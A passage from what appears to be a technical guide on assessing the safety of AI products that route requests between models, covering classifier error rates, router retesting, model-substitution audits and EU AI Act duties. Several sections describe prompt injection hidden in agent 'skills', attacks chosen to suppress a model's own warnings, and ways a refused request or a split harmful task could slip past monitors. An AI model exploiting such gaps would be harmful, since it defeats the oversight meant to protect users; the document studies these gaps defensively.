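$$0.80 \times 1\% + 0.20 \times 6\% = 2.0\%$$

The router appears to have removed two thirds of the unsafe answers. But missed requests are probably not typical. A message that hides its purpose from the classifier may hide it from the model as well, and a person who describes despair indirectly may get a cheerful, unsuitable reply for the same reason. If the default model fails on 15% of the missed requests, the rate is

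$$0.80 \times 1\% + 0.20 \times 15\% = 3.8\%$$

The default model's overall failure rate is still 6%, so it would have failed on only 3.75% of the requests that the router caught. The router is therefore catching the requests on which the default model was less likely to fail. If the default model failed on 26% of the missed requests, the router would achieve nothing, because the default model would have failed on only 1% of the caught requests, the same rate as the model that received them.

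An operator who reports only recall and the two models' average unsafe rates can't distinguish these cases. The assessor should ask the operator to report the default model's results on the missed requests separately.

Risky requests that the classifier misses are hard to find in live traffic. If 0.1% of a million messages are risky and the classifier has 80% recall, it misses 200 of them. A reviewer who reads 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged messages would expect to find about two. Reading messages that scored just below the threshold is more efficient, but it overlooks risky messages with very low scores. Operators can also run a slower and better classifier over a large sample, or insert test conversations with known answers. If they use test conversations, the measured recall depends heavily on which ones they choose, as with GPT-5's biology monitors.

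### False alarms

The same million messages show why most flags may be wrong. If the classifier also flags 1% of harmless messages, the counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 800 | 200 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only 800 of the 10,790 flagged messages, about 7%, are risky. The assumed rate of 0.1% is realistic for distress. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.03% signs of heightened emotional attachment, and 0.01% signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap, so together they make up at most 0.09%. For suicidal messages alone, the share of correct flags would fall to about 4%.

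OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. One would therefore expect a classifier with good recall to draw complaints about harmless prompts, like those in September 2025. These complaints don't show that the classifier was badly made, though it may have been.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to the harmless messages. If 9,990 people get a slightly more careful reply, the harm is small, except to those who strongly prefer the model they chose. A biologist or security researcher who repeatedly gets a weaker model loses more, and blocking their requests would be worse still. If the destination model gives unsafe answers to 1% of the 800 risky requests, blocking all flagged requests would prevent eight unsafe answers and refuse 9,990 harmless requests. Preventing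 eight answers about bioweapons could justify those refusals, unless the destination model lacks the knowledge to give useful ones, but preventing eight mild insults would not.

A second, slower check can reduce the false alarms. Suppose it reviews only the flagged messages, keeps the flag on 95% of the risky ones and removes it from 90% of the harmless ones. The router then switches 760 risky messages and 999 harmless ones, so 43% of the switches are correct. Recall falls from 80% to 76%, and the unsafe rate in the first calculation rises from 2.0% to 2.2%.

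An assessor can learn little from a fallback rate alone, as Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 illustrates. If 5% of sessions include a fallback and one session in 1,000 is dangerous, at least 98% of the sessions with a fallback are harmless. Many of those fallbacks would still be correct under Anthropic's rule, because it also covered ordinary biology. An assessor should therefore ask whether "false positive" means a request outside the stated category or one that could do no harm.

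### How long a switch lasts

Turley described switches that last for one message, whereas a switch in the Claude app lasts until the user switches back. Anthropic's API keeps using the model that took over for about an hour in the same conversation, if later requests allow fallbacks.

How long a switch away from the default model lasts matters as much as moderate changes in the classifier's recall. Suppose a person sends five messages that all show distress, and the classifier catches each with 80% probability, independently of the others. If each switch lasts for one message, the default model answers one of the five on average and has a 67% chance of answering at least one. If the first flag switches the rest of the conversation too, the default model answers 0.25 messages on average.

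Longer switches also prolong mistakes. If errors were independent, a harmless conversation of 20 messages with a 1% false-alarm rate per message would have an 18% chance of at least one wrong flag, and the user would then get the other model for the rest of the conversation. Real errors are not independent, because similar messages tend to get similar scores, so an assessor should measure recall over whole conversations instead of calculating it from single messages.

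A lasting switch seems better suited to distress, because the model switched to should be good for most purposes and missing a message could have serious consequences. The choice is harder for cyber requests. A lasting switch hinders someone who spreads an attack over several messages, but a single false alarm can leave a developer with a weaker model for an afternoon. Anthropic's classifiers also read files and web pages, so an outsider could plant text that causes a fallback in someone else's session. This would make the help that person gets weaker but not more dangerous.

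### When the flag comes from the model itself

Some proposed safeguards rely on the working model to notice an attack. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina tested this on recorded runs in which attackers had hidden instructions in an AI agent's "skills", the packages of guidance it loads for particular tasks. Harm occurred in 0.37% of the runs where the agent remarked on the suspicious content and in 63.09% of the runs where it didn't. A safeguard based on these remarks would appear almost perfect, but the same automated judge recorded both the remarks and the harm, which may explain part of the difference.

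Bhatti and Vaddina then simulated an attacker who knows which model is answering and chooses among three to six published attack templates. The attacker picked a template using half of the repeated runs, and the researchers measured its effect on the other half. GPT-5.4's rate of noticing the attack fell from 22.6% to 3.0%. The other models' rates did not change because they were already at their lowest.

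The last step combined the recorded runs into a routed system. The system kept the first model's run if that model flagged the injected instructions, and otherwise replaced it with a fallback model's run. Two of the models never flagged anything and a third did so in only two of 420 runs, so the fallback handled 94% to 98% of the tasks.

An attack that suppresses warnings reduced this system's estimated harm by 4.9 to 10.6 percentage points when all the fallback models were included. This happened because one fallback, Claude Sonnet 4.6, resisted every template except one, and the attacker gave up that template when choosing ones that would go unnoticed. Without Sonnet in the pool, the same attack increased estimated harm by 2.3 to 8.9 points.

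An evaluator who measured only the flag would have seen the safeguard get worse in both cases. The numbers have limited scope because they come from recombined old runs and assume that the flag arrives before the agent acts. The runs cover only data theft, and 91% of the runs without defences come from one domain. Anthropic's classifiers are separate systems and may be harder to manipulate than a model's own remarks. But any design of this kind should still depend on the fallback, so an assessor should repeat the attack with each possible destination and measure the final harm.

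### Routers that learn when safety matters

The products above add a safety rule to a system that otherwise chooses models for quality or cost. In the October 2026 preprint *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues propose building both considerations into one router. They call the method security-conditioned routing and the router SCRouter.

SCRouter chooses a model and also a token budget, the maximum length of the answer. For each combination $a$, it predicts how useful the answer to request $x$ would be, $\hat Q_U$, and how secure, $\hat Q_S$. A small probe estimates the probability $w(x)$ that the request is one where security matters. The router combines the two predictions as

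$$\hat Q(x,a) = \big(1-w(x)\big)\,\hat Q_U(x,a) + w(x)\,\hat Q_S(x,a)$$

The router then subtracts a penalty for the expected cost and picks the combination with the highest score. If the probe gives a request a weight of 0.9, security counts nine times as much as usefulness, and a weight of 0.1 reverses the ratio. A request that the probe mistakenly gives a low weight is therefore routed mainly for usefulness, even if the router can predict exactly which model would refuse it.

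The researchers tested 12 open models with 12 token budgets on 38,869 requests. The models' rankings for usefulness and security differed considerably. Foundation-Sec-8B, a model specialised in security work, came first for security and ninth for usefulness, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B came ninth for security and fourth for usefulness. Qwen3-Coder-30B was most secure with a budget of 120 tokens, presumably because a refusal is short, but it needed about 4,000 to reach its best usefulness score.

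Their main measure is how much of the gap between random choice and a perfect router each method closes, averaged over cost levels. The table compares the largest version of SCRouter with two earlier routers.

| Router | All requests, familiar sources | Security requests, familiar sources | Security requests, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRouter-L | 60.9% | 72.0% | 47.3% |
| R2-Router | 48.0% | 39.1% | 0.3% |
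| RADAR (linear) | 39.2% | 27.4% | 19.9% |

R2-Router chose from the same models and budgets as SCRouter, so its near-random score on new security requests is good evidence that a single measure of quality isn't enough. Predicting usefulness and security separately contributed more to SCRouter's performance than anything else the researchers tested. Its overall score on familiar sources fell by 11.0 points without separate predictions, compared with 6.9 points when every request had the same security weight.

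The probe is the weak point. It correctly identified 99.6% of security requests from familiar sources but only 74.2% from new ones. With the unsafe rates from the earlier example, 6% and 1%, and typical missed requests, that drop in recall would raise the rate for risky requests from about 1.0% to 2.3%. The probe also misclassified 13.3% of ordinary requests from new sources. If one request in 1,000 were risky, fewer than 1% of its positive classifications would be correct. (SCRouter uses the probe's estimate as a weight and not as a yes-or-no flag, so these figures only approximate its behaviour.)

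SCRouter's gains on new sources may not conflict with Bhatti and Vaddina's finding that safety routing adds little when requests change, because the two studies use different baselines. Zhang and colleagues mainly compare SCRouter with other routers and with random choice, whereas Bhatti and Vaddina compare their router with the single model that performed best on the training data. SCRouter could outperform every other router and still do no better on security requests than a rule that sends everything the probe flags to Foundation-Sec-8B. An operator considering SCRouter should test that rule first, since it would be much easier to maintain.

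"Security" in this benchmark also includes avoiding stereotypes and predicting incomes fairly, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean fewer dangerous answers. The tests use single messages, and the ordinary requests are mostly exam questions, mathematics and general instructions. They wouldn't show how often SCRouter treats a nurse's question about overdoses as an attack. An operator would have to measure that with harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

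## Retesting after changes, and routers run by third parties

An assessment of a routed product describes the product as it was during the test. OpenAI continuously trained GPT-5's router on user behaviour, so the same prompt could go to a different model a month later. Operators also adjust thresholds, replace models and change default settings, and users' requests change. Repeating every test after every change would cost too much, but most changes leave much of the earlier evidence valid.

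### What to retest after each change

The table lists changes that should trigger a retest, with the smallest adequate retest for each.

| Change | Results that still hold | Smallest adequate retest |
|---|---|---|
| Router retrained or threshold moved | Pinned results for every model | Run the old prompts through the router, look up the pinned answers, and repeat the rerouting attacks |
| Member model updated, replaced or added | Pinned results for the other models | Test the new model's safety, capabilities and safeguard coverage, then conversations that switch to and from it |
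| Usage limit changed | All pinned results | Estimate the fallback's new share of traffic and trigger the switch once |
| Default setting or subscription plan changed | Pinned results for settings already tested | Recalculate the unsafe rate for each affected group of users |
| System message or tools changed | Most capability results | Repeat the pinned safety tests on every model that receives the change |
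| Filter or safety classifier changed | Pinned results without filters | Test end to end with harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them |
| Users' requests changed | Pinned results for the old kinds of request | Route a fresh sample of traffic and test the models on whatever is new in it |

Each retest should finish with a small end-to-end sample to check that the change did only what the operator intended. Replacing a model usually requires the most retesting. It can also cause an unchanged router to route requests badly, because the router learned the old model's strengths, which may differ from the new model's.

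An operator that trains its router continuously has no single update after which to retest, but it can run a fixed set of prompts through the router every day, say 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful ones. This takes little compute because no model has to answer the prompts. If the router has no random element, any change in a prompt's route means that the router has changed. The operator should count the routes of harmful prompts separately, since these could change while each model's share of all the prompts stays the same.

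Some routers choose models partly at random. In an example configuration for LiteLLM's *autorouter v2*, the router sends each simple request to one of two models at random, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The same update lets operators keep a whole session on the model chosen for its first message, whereas the router previously classified every message separately. Turning this option on can change which model answers later messages in a conversation, and tests that use only single messages would not detect the change.

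### A changed route share with unchanged models

Take the two GPT-5 models from the earlier example, with unsafe rates of 0.5% and 6.6% on jailbreak prompts. Suppose the operator retrains the router on user preferences. Users dislike waiting, so the reasoning model's share of these prompts falls from 30% to 10%. The blended rate was 4.77%, and it becomes

$$0.10 \times 0.5\% + 0.90 \times 6.6\% = 5.99\%$$

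On 10,000 such prompts, the product would give about 599 unsafe answers instead of 477, an increase of roughly a quarter, even though every pinned result in the old assessment is still correct.

This calculation assumes that the prompts that changed route are typical. In a test set of 2,000, there would be 400 of them. If they are typical, the product gives about 24 more unsafe answers, and the unsafe rate rises by 1.2 percentage points. If the fast model fails on 15% of them and the reasoning model on 1%, the product gives 56 more, and the rate rises by 2.8 points. The assessor can calculate the actual increase without generating new answers, because they already have both models' pinned answers to each prompt.

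### What became of ChatGPT's router

OpenAI made a much larger change of this kind four months after GPT-5's launch. In a release note dated 11 December 2025, it ended automatic switching to reasoning for users of the Free and Go plans. These users now got GPT-5.2 Instant by default but could still choose the Thinking model from a menu. Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default* quotes OpenAI as saying the change was "to maximise choice". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* credits Wired with spotting the note.

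Press reports gave other reasons. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a short summary of that reporting, states that the router raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and that it hurt daily user numbers because people preferred speed. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. The 7% figure is a rare public indication of what share of ChatGPT use goes to reasoning models, but it is second-hand, and it isn't clear whether it counts messages or people.

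If the 7% figure does count messages, the withdrawal may have changed little. With GPT-5's launch figures, sending those messages to the fast model would add about 0.4 percentage points to the unsafe rate on jailbreak prompts. The models had changed by December, so this only shows the scale. But the router may have sent jailbreaks to the reasoning model much more often than ordinary requests. If it had been sending 60% of them there, the withdrawal would have added about 3.7 points. OpenAI hasn't published the share of jailbreaks that went to the reasoning model.

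The models changed too. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to remove GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking from ChatGPT starting on 13 February 2026. That was only six months after launch, and it made the launch results for the two main models outdated as evidence about ChatGPT.

Later that year, the menu offered modes instead of named models. TechRadar's *ChatGPT facilite enfin le choix du bon modèle* reported that Instant ran GPT-5.3 while Thinking ran GPT-5.5, and that automatic selection was on by default for paying users. An assessor who recorded only "ChatGPT, GPT-5.5" could easily have tested a different model.

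With GPT-6, the model a user gets depends largely on their subscription. Paying users get GPT-6 Sol, while Free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna, which Engadget's *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* describes as less capable. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Gets GPT-6 And Intelligent UI For Interactive Answers* reports that the Pro thinking level runs on GPT-6 Astra and that paid plans can still select the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has dropped automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro, but ChatGPT still switches automatically for safety and usage limits.

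A free account is enough to reach Luna, so an attacker doesn't need a specially worded prompt. This makes the steering claim easier to test and easier for an attacker to break. In OpenAI's tests, Luna resisted fewer biology attacks than Sol but more cybersecurity attacks, so an attacker's best choice of plan depends on the task. An assessment of ChatGPT today should report results for each plan.

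### Checking which model answered

An outsider can't retest a route without knowing which model replied. Some products label their answers, as the Claude app does after a fallback, while ChatGPT's safety routing named the model only when a user asked. Logs are better because they cover every request. The gateway from TrueFoundry, a company that sells routing software, counts each decision by both the model tier it chose and the tier it actually used. Comparing the two would show how often something overrode the router's choice.

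Labels and logs come from the operator, who may be mistaken or dishonest. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, cite a study of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8% of the services failed a check of the model's identity. One service sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a provider might also substitute a model unintentionally.

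#### How a statistical audit works

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed an audit that needs only the text of the replies and a copy of the model that the service claims to run. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts, then uses the copy to calculate how surprising each reply is:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprisal of token $t$, which is high when the claimed model assigns that token a low probability. $H_t$ is the expected surprisal at that point under the claimed model, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the surprisal. A reply from the claimed model will usually score near zero, but a reply from another model may contain several words that the claimed model would rarely generate, which raises the score.

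Honest services can also produce unusual scores, because each chooses its own settings, such as a default system message or the temperature (which controls how random the text is). These settings tend to shift the scores of all the replies together, while a substitute model that answers one request in ten produces a few strange replies. The auditor therefore finds the temperature that brings the sum of the 200 scores closest to zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3.

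To decide how many replies are too many, the researchers simulated honest services with 16 to 19 combinations of settings. They set the limit, which came to between five and eight replies out of 200, so that none of these services would exceed it more than about 5% of the time.

The audit's highest false-alarm rate was 6.9% across 26 ordinary services that the researchers treated as honest. The table shows how often the audit caught a service that replaced 10% of its answers, for some of the substitutes tested.

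| Claimed model | Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B | 89% | 100% |

The audit caught at least 69% of such services in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and reply length. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised the 33% to 62%. One audit cost less than \$0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor, so a customer could repeat it every week.

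When the substitute was the previous release running on its developer's own platform, the audit of long replies caught at most 7% of the cheating services, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. This matters for safety because a model's refusals can change a good deal between releases even if its style barely does.

A positive result doesn't prove substitution. The audit flagged one service 79% of the time on short replies and 99% on long ones, but that service openly adds its own system message. The audit also flagged some services running a compressed version of Gemma.

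#### What an audit can't tell an assessor of a router

Mei and colleagues built their cheating services by replacing answers at random, but a router chooses a model based on the request's content. A service that sent only harmful requests to a cheaper model could pass an audit that used ordinary conversations, code and mathematics. An assessor could run the method on harmful prompts, but only after recalibrating it. Because the method needs a copy of the claimed model, outsiders can't use it on closed models such as those in ChatGPT and Claude.

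The method from Zhang, Zhang and Qin needs only sample replies from a trusted source, not a copy of the model. It asks a service for random numbers or strings, because each model's supposedly random output has its own pattern. When a service replaced 30% of its answers with another model's, the method detected this with 80 requests 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of tests. These figures cover 218 of 272 pairs of models. The models in the other 54 pairs were hard to tell apart, often because they were closely related.

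This method can also estimate the fraction of replaced answers, typically to within about four percentage points when it has samples from the substitute. The estimate may not be a reliable way to measure a route share from outside, because the method asks only for a random digit. A router that judges complexity might send all such simple requests to its cheapest model, and the estimate would then not show where it sends a request for help with a weapon.

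*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, and detected 95% of simulated services that replaced 15% of their answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares each reply with many that the auditor generates from the claimed model. In the comparison by Mei and colleagues, an adapted version of this test caught none of the services that replaced 10% of their answers. The test's limit had to allow for the same wide range of honest settings, so the result may not reflect how well the test works with a narrower range. An assessor who can get the operator's cooperation should ask for routing logs and use an audit to check them.

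### Routers that mix several companies' models

Cloudflare's Auto Router and NVIDIA's NeMo Switchyard, both released in 2026, let a product use models from different companies. Auto Router, which is in public beta, picks a model for each request. Switchyard is open-source software that customers can build into their own systems. It translates between OpenAI's and Anthropic's API formats, so a product can change models without being rewritten.

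Switchyard can also change models in the middle of an agent's task. Business Standard describes a coding agent that uses a strong model to understand a bug, then a smaller one to write the repair. The strong model is called again only if the software tests fail, so code that passes its tests but contains a security flaw could be accepted without escalation, as unsafe answers can in a cascade.

Auto Router takes stakes into account, but InfoQ reports that practitioners have questioned how well it does this over a long agent session. The concern is reasonable, because the twentieth step of a task may be a short instruction to run a command, with no indication that the command deletes a customer's records.

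#### Who has tested the combination

Router companies have mostly published figures on cost and accuracy. NVIDIA claims that Switchyard kept the accuracy of a leading model at roughly a third of the cost of using Claude Opus 4.8 alone. Business Standard notes that this result comes from internal benchmarks. TrueFoundry compared its router with Claude Opus 5 in about 4,700 calls on 16 public datasets. These tests would not show whether the mixture of models gives more harmful answers than one model.

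The models' developers have tested them separately, with their own safeguards, and can't be expected to have tested every mixture. From the 70 or more models that Cloudflare offers, a customer could choose over 54,000 sets of three, and the customer is often the only party that knows which models are in the set. Given a routing log, 70 sets of pinned results, one for each model, would be enough to predict the unsafe rate of any of these mixtures on single requests. A router company could publish these results and save its customers most of the testing.

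Gateways commonly retry a request elsewhere when a model fails, so an assessor should test separately whether a safety refusal counts as a failure. If it does, a cybersecurity request that Anthropic's classifiers block could go automatically to another company's model that has no such classifier.

#### What each party can see

| Party | Usually sees | Usually doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a member model | Requests that reach its own model, and its own safety flags | Requests that went to other companies |
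| Company running a hosted router | Requests passing through it, and their routes | The developers' internal monitoring |
| Company whose product uses the router | Its users' prompts and the answers | The developers' internal monitoring |
| User | The answer, and perhaps a label | Why that model answered |

Cloudflare points out that when a company uses several providers, none of them sees all of its AI use. A monitor at one provider would therefore struggle to catch a user who splits a harmful task between two providers' models. The company using the gateway could put the parts together, because Cloudflare promises a dashboard with every request and the exact prompts and responses in *Unifying Workers AI and AI Gateway into a single AI control plane*. But that company may have neither the staff nor the expertise to look for biological threats.

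A similar gap can arise in enforcement if the router company buys access to a model under its own account. The model's developer may then be unable to tell end users apart, and banning the account would cut off all of them. An assessor should ask whose account each request uses and who can block the person who sent it.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes models from systems. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks and can be built into many applications. According to the Act's introductory text, a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. A routed product is therefore a system that contains several models. A small classifier that only picks a model presumably isn't general enough to count as a general-purpose model itself.

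| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Document the model, inform companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data (Article 53) | The provider of each general-purpose model |
| Evaluate and attack the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model (Article 55) | The provider of each general-purpose model with systemic risk |
| Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious (Article 50) | The provider of a system that interacts with people |
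| Manage risks, test the system, keep logs and arrange human oversight (Articles 8 to 15) | The provider of a high-risk system |

OpenAI provides both the models and the system in ChatGPT. A company that builds a product on other companies' models normally provides only the system. Choosing among models doesn't change them, so routing alone would presumably not make that company responsible for the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

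For ordinary chatbots, each model's provider may have to evaluate its own model, but no article specifically requires anyone to test the mixture that a router creates. Article 50 doesn't require the product to name the model that answered. Developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk don't have to supply documentation to companies that build on those models, so the operator may know least about these models, which may be the cheapest in its pool.

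For high-risk systems, by contrast, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider's duties cover the whole system, including the router. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the original assessment. A company with a continuously trained router would therefore benefit from stating at the start how far each model's route share may move.

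Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. It exempts suppliers who publish their tools under a free and open-source licence. A company that built its hiring software on a commercial hosted router could demand such an agreement, but one that used Switchyard probably could not, and would itself have to examine the router.
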